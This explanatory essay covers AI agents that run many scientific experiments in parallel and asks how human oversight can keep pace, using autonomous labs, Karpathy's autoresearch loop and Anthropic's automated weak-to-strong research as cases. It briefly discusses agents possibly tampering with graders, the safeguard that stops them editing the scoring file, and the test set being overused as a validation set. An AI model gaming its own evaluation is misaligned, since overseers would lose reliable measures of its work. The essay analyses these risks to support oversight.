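# Can AI augment researchers by running many experiments in parallel, and what does that mean for scientific oversight?

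## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

AI agents can now plan, run and analyse hundreds of scientific experiments at the same time. Under one proposal, researchers choose the questions and judge the results, and agents do most of the work in between. A researcher would describe a line of inquiry in the evening and return in the morning to several hundred finished runs, each with its data and a short write-up, rather than setting up one experiment and waiting for the result before deciding what to try next. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, expects science to move this way. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, she describes a day that starts with a review of the overnight runs, though she adds that agents are not fully reliable yet.

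The researcher with agents may not be better off, because reading three hundred write-ups at five minutes each takes twenty-five hours. The proposal therefore raises the questions of whether agents working in parallel make researchers more productive, and whether scientific oversight can keep up with what the agents produce. Scientific oversight here means all the ways people catch error and misconduct in research.

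### Agents and experiments

An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, such as a literature database, a programming environment or the controls of a laboratory robot. It plans and carries out steps without a person dictating each one. Unlike a chatbot that answers queries, an agent can break its goal into parts and run several subagents on them at once. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of such systems in computing, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classify a system as a research agent if it, rather than a human, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research. A person who prompts a model at every step is not using a research agent in this sense.

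Computing researchers use the word "experiment" loosely to mean changing a program and then running it to measure the effect. For example, an agent might alter how a small language model learns, train it and record the score. No one has to handle physical materials, so a laboratory can run as many experiments at once as it has processors for.

In data analysis, the observations already exist, and an experiment means asking a new question about them. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a case from October 2026. Researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research had data on how 1,947 gene disruptions affect mouse brain cells. They ran 1,946 agents in parallel to connect the results with the scientific literature, and had the agents' interpretations in 32 minutes. The team projected that one person would need months to a year for the same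 job, but EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on assumed reading times, not a timed comparison. The agents produced leads, such as a possible link between cholesterol transport and nerve cell degeneration, and only new experiments can show whether the leads are right.

A bench experiment changes something physical, which people or robots have to handle. In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software chooses some or all of them. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, for example, robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with x-rays. An AI agent then interprets the measurements and proposes the next round. If a rack jams at night, graduate students get an alert.

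### Serial and parallel work

Experiments are serial when each starts only after the previous one has produced a result, and parallel when a batch of them runs at the same time. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* has an example of each. In the A-Lab, every result informs the next experiment. At Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories, visitors one afternoon saw dozens of experiments running at once.

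If one experiment lasts *d* days and a project needs *r* rounds that each depend on the last, the project takes at least *r* × *d* days, however many experiments the laboratory can run in parallel. Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s, measured how strains of yeast grow. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day and that a typical one ran for four days. At that rate, a thousand independent experiments would take about five days, but a thousand that each depended on the one before would take 4,000 days, or about eleven years, even with more robots.

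Some steps have to wait for physical reasons, since nobody can measure a culture before it has grown. Others have to wait because the researcher needs the last result to decide which experiment is worth doing next. Computer scientists call the formal version of this active learning. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (2017) gives Adam as an example, since its software chose experiments to keep down the total cost of identifying the genes it was looking for. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, note that laboratories which choose each experiment by algorithm reach their objective with markedly fewer experiments than an exhaustive search would take. Running a batch in parallel saves time but gives up some of that reduction, because nobody can use the batch's results to choose the experiments within it.

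Large projects often combine parallel and sequential experiments. When OpenAI connected an agent to Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells, the system ran more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds. Reactions in the same round could run at the same time, but each round could start only after the previous one had finished.

### Augmentation and automation

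Augmentation means using AI to extend what a human researcher can do, while the human still does part of the work. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* gives a clear example. In 2014, Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna, and some fellow physicists had spent months at a blackboard looking for an arrangement of lasers, crystals and mirrors that would let them observe a particular quantum state. Krenn gave the problem to Melvin, a program he had written, and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced a design. Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, liked it, and four years later the experiment worked. People chose the problem, judged the design and built the apparatus.

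Automation means using AI to do a task without human involvement. The designers of the robot Adam aimed for this. Adam's software generated hypotheses about which yeast genes encode which enzymes, designed and ran the tests, and interpreted the growth curves. People only had to supply yeast strains and consumables.

Automation and augmentation can both describe the same project. An agent that carries out a whole experiment alone has automated that experiment, but the scientist's research as a whole is still augmented if she chose the question and will judge the answer. Fox and Martens place automated laboratories on a scale from 0, where humans perform every step, to 5, where the system also forms the hypotheses and interprets the results with minimal human involvement. At level 4, the software proposes and runs one experiment after another while people oversee the goals and the safety of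 the work. The proposal to augment researchers extends to about level 4. Fox and Martens also warn that a higher level isn't necessarily better, since a well-run laboratory at level 2 may be worth more to its users than a fragile one at level 4.

### Validation and verification

Validation is testing whether an idea is true of the world. For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates from his own reading and expertise, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes hypotheses, picked three. According to Google DeepMind, tests on live human liver cells showed that neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. This is a single case chosen by the agent's maker, but it shows that validating a hypothesis like this requires someone to obtain the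 cells and treat them.

Verification is checking that researchers did what they reported and that their conclusion follows. For example, a 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction to the paper followed. These researchers needed the data to raise their doubts, but not a laboratory of their own.

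In mathematics the two are nearly the same. An agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and a proof that passes is correct. Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have succeeded in mathematics and program search because each check costs almost nothing, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Fields use the words differently, though. Fox and Martens use "validation" to mean showing that an automated procedure gives the same results as an accepted manual one.

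### The layers of scientific oversight

Researchers' own checks catch the most common failures: a bug in the code, a swapped label, a dead culture, an implausibly good number. These checks include controls. Adam grew each altered yeast strain alongside unaltered yeast, with and without the nutrient in question, so that a general failure to grow would not be mistaken for the effect of a missing gene. Such checks depend on someone who knows the subject well examining the work. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads on Co-Scientist, says that a single invented claim on page ten of an agent's output can invalidate all of it.

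Statistical safeguards protect against errors that arise by chance, which careful lab work cannot reveal. They include repeating experiments enough times, setting a threshold for what counts as a finding, fixing the analysis plan in advance, and holding back data for a final test. These safeguards matter more as the number of experiments grows. At the usual threshold, a test of a false idea has a one in twenty chance of appearing to succeed, so two hundred such tests will yield about ten apparent successes. Statistical safeguards offer much less protection against an instrument that is wrong in the same direction every time.

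Peer reviewers are specialists who read a paper, usually before a journal publishes it. They can spot conclusions that go beyond the data, missing controls and earlier work that the writers overlooked. But they seldom rerun anything, so they depend on what the writers disclose. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems. The makers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the traces (records of what the agent did) needed to reproduce a run.

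Replication means another team repeats the work. It exposes flukes and results that depend on one laboratory's equipment or on a step nobody wrote down, but it can miss a mistake in the reasoning. Adam's growth tests with eleven nutrients agreed with the hypothesis that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and the robot's software recorded it as confirmed. Adam's makers later judged the conclusion wrong, though they allowed that the gene may do two jobs. The gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth curves, and Adam's model of yeast left out that kind of regulation. Another team repeating the tests would probably have got the same curves, so finding the error took someone who knew what the model left out.

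All of these checks assume that the underlying records are genuine. An outside audit tests that assumption. People from outside the research team, with the authority to demand raw data, ask where it came from. In May 2025, after an internal review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a study of AI in a materials laboratory by one of its doctoral students, and said the work should be withdrawn from public discourse. By then the study had circulated for six months, and Quanta Magazine had reported its striking results.

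### From Licklider to the agents of 2026

The idea of leaving goals and judgement to people came before machines could do the rest. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time on preparation, such as finding information, converting it and plotting graphs. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from automation, which he thought left people with the jobs that engineers had failed to mechanise. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach,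 understand and solve a complex problem, and imagined an architect whose computer "clerk" calculates the glare from each window. The robot scientists of the 2000s were designed for full automation instead. Adam, which started work at the end of 2005, tested 20 hypotheses about yeast genes and confirmed 12, three of which its makers checked by hand. They also recorded its investigations in a formal language, as a tree of more than 10,000 linked elements, so each claim could be traced to its evidence.

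Language models made research agents far more general, but Ding and colleagues argue that the built-in checking of earlier agents did not carry over. In 2023 chemists connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to laboratory tools. The developers of one such system, ChemCrow, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when grading its own work. From 2024 other groups built "AI scientists" that go from an idea to a finished manuscript. By late 2026 some projects were using hundreds of agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports a discovery that the company's Claude agents made with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 sequences before researchers confirmed the result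 in the laboratory, and the enzymes' function in nature is still unknown. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week trial in which 35 laboratories supplied topics, hardware and budgets, and 936 agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory where the trial began, 20 openly corrected their own claims before the studies came out. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas, though most of their experiments concerned fairly small language models, where running code can settle almost any dispute.

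## Dividing the work between researcher and AI

Maier's trial suggests a simple division of labour, in which people supply the ideas while agents run and check the code. Other researchers want people and AI to share every stage of the work, and some expect people to do steadily less of it. They disagree about how long human judgement will add something that AI cannot, and about whether researchers who delegate most of their work can keep that judgement sharp.

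### Co-improvement

Self-improving AI does the research needed to build better AI without human involvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research division, call the goal of building it misguided. They propose that developers instead pursue "co-improvement" by building AI specifically to do research with people, so that both get better at it.

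People and AI would first choose a problem together by reviewing the failures of current systems and suggesting directions that nobody has tried. They would then build a benchmark (a standard test) for the problem, devise methods, design the experiments, write and run the code, and study the errors before the next round. Weston and Foerster also want joint work on safety methods and the values that AI should follow, on computing infrastructure, on applying results, and on writing papers. In larger groups, AI would gather people's views and help them reach agreement. Weston and Foerster assign no activity to people alone or to AI alone, so a laboratory that adopted their list would still have to decide who does what within each activity.

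Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be faster because the two are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. Past advances in AI often paired new data with a new method, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on the image collection ImageNet, and researchers hit many dead ends before finding these pairings. A capable AI collaborator should shorten the search. They point out that models became much better at coding once developers put effort into that skill, and they expect models to improve at collaboration in the same way if developers build tests and training data for it.

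Proponents of collaboration between researchers and AI expect it to be safer than full autonomy because people who take part at each step can see where the research is going and steer it. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need.

This is a position paper, and its claim about speed is a forecast without experimental support. The claim also depends on AI still being immature. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they expect successful co-improvement to eventually produce a system that can improve itself. As AI approaches that point, the argument from speed weakens and the case for co-improvement depends more on safety.

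### Judgement where data are sparse

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give a reason to expect the human contribution to last longer. They define judgement as the ability to "discern and evaluate the practical and normative significance" of how the world is or might be. Someone with good judgement is sensitive to context, weighs conflicting aims (including ethical ones), understands how an outcome would feel to the people affected, guesses at causes and draws analogies. AI models are strongest at interpolation, or filling in the gaps between many known examples. A chemist designing a molecule can often draw on thousands of earlier ones, but a physicist facing an observation that no theory predicted has few examples and has to make an informed guess.

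Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and running them. They find a use for human judgement in all four. For the first stage, they describe a study by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan of how judges decide whom to detain before trial. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people then compared the original and altered faces. They described the faces more likely to lead to release as better groomed and fuller. The algorithm had found the pattern, but people had to put it into words as a testable hypothesis.

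Coming up with ideas requires a researcher to pick the few combinations of existing knowledge that deserve attention. AI helps most with designs, though a scientist may still need to reject physically impossible proposals or choose between a more effective drug and a safer one. Even testing requires judgement, because how much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

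Agrawal and colleagues make clear that all this is an assumption of their model. They assume that good judgement across the full range of scientific tasks will stay hard for AI for perhaps ten years, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. One of their footnotes shows how quickly the gap can close. The ARC puzzles ask the solver to infer a rule from a few worked examples, which is close to what they mean by reasoning from sparse data. In early 2024 leading models struggled to score above 9%. By the end of that year a model had scored 87.5%, and by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2% on a harder version, where an individual human scores about 60%. Solving grid puzzles is very different from judging which anomaly is worth a year's work, but a laboratory would be unwise to base a ten-year plan on the assumption that AI will keep finding such judgement hard.

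*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) defends the scientist's role on grounds that don't depend on what AI can do. It reserves five things for the scientist: posing the problem, choosing the physical model and owning its assumptions, predicting the result before the run, specifying the checks, and taking final responsibility. It treats posing the problem, owning the model and taking responsibility as part of what doing science means, so better AI would not change who should do them. That may well be right about responsibility. But the argument rests on a definition, and a company that only wants results could accept the definition and still leave people out.

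### The case for a smaller human share

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, thinks researchers should leave the work to AI wherever they can. In March 2026 he left an agent alone for two days to improve the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do the same with swarms of agents, which would tune small models and try the best ideas on bigger ones while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". After he had spent months tuning his own setup by hand, an agent found adjustments in one night that he had missed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he concluded that researchers trust their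 intuition too much and should get out of the way.

He says, however, that the method only works for measures that are reasonably efficient to evaluate, and that "softer" work goes worse. This report calls such problems outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score progress on them automatically. His view is therefore closer to that of Agrawal and colleagues than his slogan suggests, since they too think AI does best with a clear objective and plenty of data. Karpathy's agent had one score to improve and 630 lines of code to work on. Few research questions are that narrow and clearly defined, and it is still unclear how much of science researchers can put into that form.

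Others work on self-improving AI because they think someone will build it anyway. Jeff Clune, who worked with Foerster in 2024 on The AI Scientist, a system for fully automated research, has since co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. He argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the technology could cure diseases and create abundance, that it is inevitable, and that people who care about safety should therefore be the ones working on it. He adds that the same methods can search AI systems for flaws. If he is right that self-improving AI is inevitable, refusing to build it achieves little, but it may be inevitable partly because so many capable people believe it is.

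Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes the idea of co-improvement but doubts that it will happen. In *Co-improving AI; RL dreams; AI labels might be annoying*, an issue of his newsletter, he wonders whether Weston and Foerster are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". He doesn't say there what would prevent it, but his later essay *Automating AI Research* (2026) suggests an answer when it points out that companies and investors are putting enormous sums into automation. OpenAI had aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and Clune's company had just raised $500 million. In May 2026 Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

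If Weston and Foerster are right that co-improvement is faster, competition need not prevent it, because companies would keep people involved out of self-interest. But if a company came to believe that its researchers were slowing the agents down, keeping them involved would mean falling behind for the sake of safety or persuading its rivals to accept the same limits.

### How delegation wears away skill

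Augmentation can also lead to automation without any pressure from competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argue that over time each leads to the other, which they call the automation-augmentation paradox. They were responding to business books that advised managers to choose augmentation over automation.

They give the example of Symrise, a fragrance company. Its master perfumers spent two years working with an AI system that drew on a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The perfumers confirmed some of the links it found between ingredients and customers, rejected others and added their own. By the end, the model was good enough to generate new formulas by itself, so augmentation had led to automation of that task. The perfumers now set the system's objectives before it generates formulas, and afterwards use it to refine the ones they select.

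That works as long as the model stays accurate. When conditions change, people have to rework it, and by then the company may have dismissed its experts or let their skills lapse. Raisch and Krakowski add that competition speeds up this loss, because a firm that automates to save money forces its rivals to follow. Their essay concerns management and rests on company cases and earlier studies, but Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, applies their argument to social science. Zhang argues that a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand cannot tell whether an agent's analysis has picked out the right themes. Zhang even claims that verification takes the same expertise as production. This is too strong for mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that its user could never have written, but it is more convincing for interviews, which have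 no such checker.

Engineers have known about a version of this problem since 1983, when Bainbridge described what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. Students may be worse off than their supervisors, since they might never acquire the skill. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that junior scientists learn by reading papers, writing code, preparing samples and inspecting data, which are the kinds of tasks a busy laboratory would delegate. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) adds that a junior researcher who delegates the planning of experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. A later section covers the evidence on how much understanding people lose.

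*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists will move up to more demanding work, directing agents rather than carrying out each step, but it also asks where the expertise to direct them will come from. Scientists already rely on instruments without understanding every transistor in them. That precedent only partly applies to agents, because a calibrated instrument does the same narrow job each time, while an agent may meet a new kind of problem on every run.

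The more practical replies allow for the loss of some skills and aim to protect the rest. Raisch and Krakowski recommend that people give up tasks that machines do better, train harder in those where people still lead, and keep responsibility for the whole process. They cite studies in which people who held overall responsibility were more vigilant and checked more. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares agents with calculators, which did not stop schools from teaching arithmetic, and recommends that students run experiments by hand even when a model has already predicted the outcome. Zhang advises established researchers to keep practising the tasks they delegate. All of this takes time that an agent would have saved, so researchers in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

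### Four questions for each task

Zhang argues that every stage of research includes some work to delegate to AI and some to keep. In a literature review, for example, an agent can summarise two hundred papers, but it takes someone who knows the field to say which findings her colleagues no longer trust. A laboratory therefore has to divide the work task by task rather than assign whole stages to either researchers or AI.

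*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task to consider when delegating it. Verifiability, criticality and reversibility matter most in research, and the first three questions below are based on them. The fourth comes from the argument about judgement.

1. Can a program grade the outcome? If so, an agent can make hundreds of attempts without anyone reading them all, provided that the grade measures what the researcher wants and the agent can't tamper with it. If only a person can grade the work, she needs to know what a good result looks like before she delegates it.
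2. What would an unnoticed error cost? A program that crashes costs an hour. A swapped label that nobody spots can cost every later experiment that relied on it.
3. Can anyone undo the step? A researcher can rerun an analysis, but she can't get back a tissue sample that she has used up or an email that an agent has sent. For steps like these, a check afterwards comes too late.
4. Who chose the question? A researcher who chose it knows why the answer matters and can say in advance what she expects. If an agent chose it, someone still has to decide whether it is worth answering, and whether the agent picked it only because the data already hinted at an answer.

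The agent can do the whole task when a program can grade the work, errors do little damage and the step is reversible. If grading takes a person but the other two conditions hold, the agent can still do the task while someone checks a random sample. If an error would do serious damage or be permanent, the agent should prepare the step and a person should approve it before it is carried out. If the decision depends on what the team values, people should make it, perhaps from options the agent has drawn up. Tomašev and colleagues add that monitoring can cost so much in high-stakes work that giving the task to a person is cheaper.

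### A drug search, task by task

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their stages with a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The table applies the four questions to an imaginary project of this kind.

| Task | Can a program grade it? | Cost of an unnoticed error | Can anyone undo it? | Who chose the question? | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the protein | No | The whole project | Yes, but months are lost | Team | People decide from a list the agent drafts |
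| Screen 6,000 abstracts | No, but a person can | Missed papers | Yes | Team | Agent screens, student checks a sample |
| Score a million molecules by computer | Yes, against known binders | Wasted laboratory tests | Yes | Team | Agent |
| Pick 50 molecules to buy | Only in part | A good drug overlooked | No, once the money is spent | Team | Agent ranks, chemist chooses |
| Test them at the bench | Only in part, through controls | A false lead | No, the tests use up scarce protein | Team | Robot runs a plan that a biologist has approved |
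| Analyse the results | Only in part | A false claim in print | Yes, until publication | Team | Agent follows a plan fixed in advance, analyst checks |
| Pursue an odd sign of toxicity | No | Months of work | Yes, but the time is lost | Agent | People decide, then run a new experiment |
| Move on to animal tests | No | Harm to animals, a doomed programme | No | Team | People |

People choose the protein because no program can grade that choice and everything else depends on it. An agent can help by collecting the evidence for each candidate, including candidates the team hadn't considered.

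Screening abstracts is a good task to delegate to an AI once the team has written down its criteria for including papers. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a literature review in which the reviewers gave an AI the titles and abstracts because their criteria were clear enough for a person to judge any one of its decisions. They point out that checking every decision would have used up most of the effort the AI saved.

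Checking a sample takes less time. Suppose the agent rejects 5,500 of the 6,000 abstracts, and a student reads a random 300 of those and finds nothing relevant. By a standard rule of thumb, when none of *n* random cases shows a fault, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/*n*. Here that is 1%, so the agent may still have missed up to 55 papers. The team might accept this for background reading but not for reports of dangerous side effects, where the student should read more. Reading the sample also lets her practise judging papers, a skill that delegation would otherwise weaken.

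For the computer scoring, the team holds back some molecules it knows to bind or not to bind, and grades the agent on how well it separates the binders from the non-binders. The agent can then try as many scoring methods as the budget allows. A good grade on known molecules doesn't guarantee success on new ones, but the team will catch a poor method in the bench tests before it does much harm.

Picking the fifty is harder to delegate to the agent, because some candidates will probably bind more tightly while others look safer. The agent can work out the best trade-offs, but choosing among them means deciding how much risk is acceptable for this disease. The chemist should also write down which molecules she expects to bind before the results arrive, so that she can compare her predictions with the results.

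The agent chose only one question in the table, the one about the sign of toxicity. That sign may be the project's most valuable finding, or it may be a chance pattern in the data. Someone who knows some toxicology should decide whether it deserves its own experiment, and the idea should not be tested on the same data that suggested it.

The team should revisit these decisions as evidence comes in. If the chemist keeps overruling the agent's ranking and the bench tests keep proving her wrong, she should probably let the agent choose. If the team switches to an unfamiliar protein with hardly any known binders, it can no longer check the computer scores against known binders, and the chemist will have to look at the scores herself.

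## Running many computer experiments at once

Scoring molecules by computer is the easiest task in the drug search to run many times at once. Most of the evidence on how well such parallel searches work comes from research on AI.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's two-day run of 700 experiments used a program he published under the name autoresearch. It has three main files:

- The evaluation file prepares the data and scores each model. The agent can read it but can't change it.
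- The training file contains a small language model and the procedure for training it. The agent edits this file and no other.
- The instruction file tells the agent in plain English what it may change, how to judge a result and when to keep a change. The researcher writes this one.

One cycle takes about six minutes. The agent edits the training file, then trains the model for exactly five minutes on a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work. It checks the score, keeps the change if the score improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It then tries another change, and continues until someone stops it.

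The score is the model's validation loss, measured here as the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. The agent can't edit the evaluation file, so it can't improve its score by changing how the score is calculated. The five-minute limit makes very different changes comparable. For example, a bigger model may learn more from each step, but it completes fewer steps in that time. But the winner is only the best model for five minutes of training on that particular chip.

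The same loop works on other problems that have a score and something to edit. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to speed up code that processes page templates. About 120 automated experiments led to 93 saved changes, one of which cut processing time by around 12%. Lütke's agent also had to run the code's existing tests, which guard against changes that make the code faster by breaking it.

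With one GPU, the agent spends five of every six minutes waiting. For the next version, Karpathy plans to have many agents explore different changes at the same time, so that the system resembles a research community more than a single doctoral student (Fortune, 2026).

### Sixteen GPUs in place of one

The company SkyPilot, whose software launches computing jobs on different clouds, gave one agent the autoresearch task and 16 GPUs. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, and lowered the validation loss from 1.003 to 0.974. The GPUs cost around $260 and the agent about $9.

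Having more GPUs changed how the agent searched. With a single GPU, it would try one change, check the result and build on whatever helped. With 16, it ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time, often arranged as a grid. For example, combining three values of one setting with four values of another makes twelve runs, which take five minutes in parallel. A grid can reveal changes that help only in combination. An agent that tests one change at a time would discard two changes that each make the model slightly worse but together make it better.

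The agent also tested six model widths at once, saw the trend, and chose a model twice as wide as the original. The table shows the gain in each phase of the run.

| Experiments (approximate) | What the agent mainly varied | Validation loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Basic training settings | 1.003 to 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.981 to 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.977 to 0.975 | 0.002 |
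| 560–700 | The optimiser, which adjusts the model during training | 0.975 to 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | 0.974 | Under 0.0001 per experiment |

About three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments. Changes to the basic settings together produced more than five times as much improvement as the wider model, which SkyPilot describes as the biggest single jump. The wider model may be the biggest gain from any individual change.

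SkyPilot estimates by simulation that one GPU would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result, so the parallel run was nine times faster. The parallel run used 16 GPUs for 8 hours, or 128 GPU-hours, which is about 1.8 times as much computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, saving 64 hours cost about $112 extra, which most laboratories would gladly pay. The speed-up was less than sixteenfold because the agent completed about 90 experiments an hour, while 16 GPUs working separately would have completed 160, at ten each.

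The 72-hour figure is harder to trust than the others. It is about the time one GPU would take to run 700 experiments at ten an hour, so the simulation apparently assumed that a serial search needs as many experiments as a parallel one. But a serial agent can learn from every result before it chooses the next experiment. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) compared their own system with the ordinary single-agent loop, which started at 0.998 and reached about 0.978 after 65 experiments, or six and a half hours at the same rate. The starting scores differ, so the two runs aren't strictly comparable, but a serial search can probably achieve most of the improvement in far less than 72 hours.

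The single agent might never achieve the rest of the improvement, though. When Gao and colleagues restarted it from an already improved model, it made 100 attempts without finding an improvement. "Nine times faster" therefore refers to how quickly the agent ran experiments, and the speed-up in finding improvements could be smaller or larger.

### Differences between chips and between runs

Thirteen of the 16 GPUs were Nvidia H100s and three were the faster H200s. An H200 runs about 9% more training steps in five minutes, so an identical program scored about 0.005 better on it. That is more than the gain from the wider model (0.004) and much more than the later gains of 0.002 and 0.001. SkyPilot gives the 0.975 as an H200 score but doesn't state which chip produced the 0.977 before it. If it was an H100, the change of chip could explain the whole improvement.

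The agent worked this out without being told that the chips differed. From then on it screened ideas on the H100s and repeated the best two or three on the H200s. The repeats were useful because one setting sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. Someone looking only at the falling line on the chart could easily have missed the problem.

Chance differences between runs also limit what we can conclude from the late phases. The same program gets slightly different scores with different random seeds. Gao and colleagues reran several versions of the same task and estimated a standard deviation of about 0.0007 from seed to seed. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 × √2, or 0.001. This is as large as the gain from tuning the optimiser, and an agent that picks the best of ten noisy runs will often pick a lucky one. The gain may still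 be real, but establishing that would take repeated runs on one type of chip.

### Nine agents on an open problem

Autoresearch improves a program that already works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a study in which nine agents worked on an unsolved problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this, researchers let a small model stand in for the people and a larger one for the capable system. The small model, the teacher, labels examples to train the larger model, the student, and gets many of the labels wrong. Ideally the student, which already has abilities the teacher lacks, learns the task without learning the teacher's mistakes.

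Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the set-up in detail. The student was about eight times the size of the teacher, and both were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

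The best possible accuracy is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the best possible accuracy, and its score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum, upload code for the others, and send predictions to a remote server that returned the score. The correct labels stayed on the server.

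The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents' 800 hours is far more than two people work in a week. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning that the agents were developing their methods on the same data used to score them. Even so, these advantages don't easily explain a gap as wide as 0.23 to 0.97, and the agents' methods were often sensible. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them. Another, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped them.

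### Different starting points

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction. One agent, for instance, was told to try tools for looking inside the model, and another to consider giving some examples more weight. A second team of nine got no directions. Its agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly versions of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they made much less progress than the first team, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

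Wen and colleagues measured this loss of variety. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, then calculated the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. It falls to about 1.6 bits if they split evenly among three families, and to zero if they all work on the same one. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly, while the directed team stayed varied. Each condition had only one team, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

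In trial runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, such as a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. They did even worse when they worked through a list of specific ideas that Claude had drawn up in advance, because they committed to ideas that sounded good but often failed in practice. Without this guidance, an agent would test the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment before running a full one.

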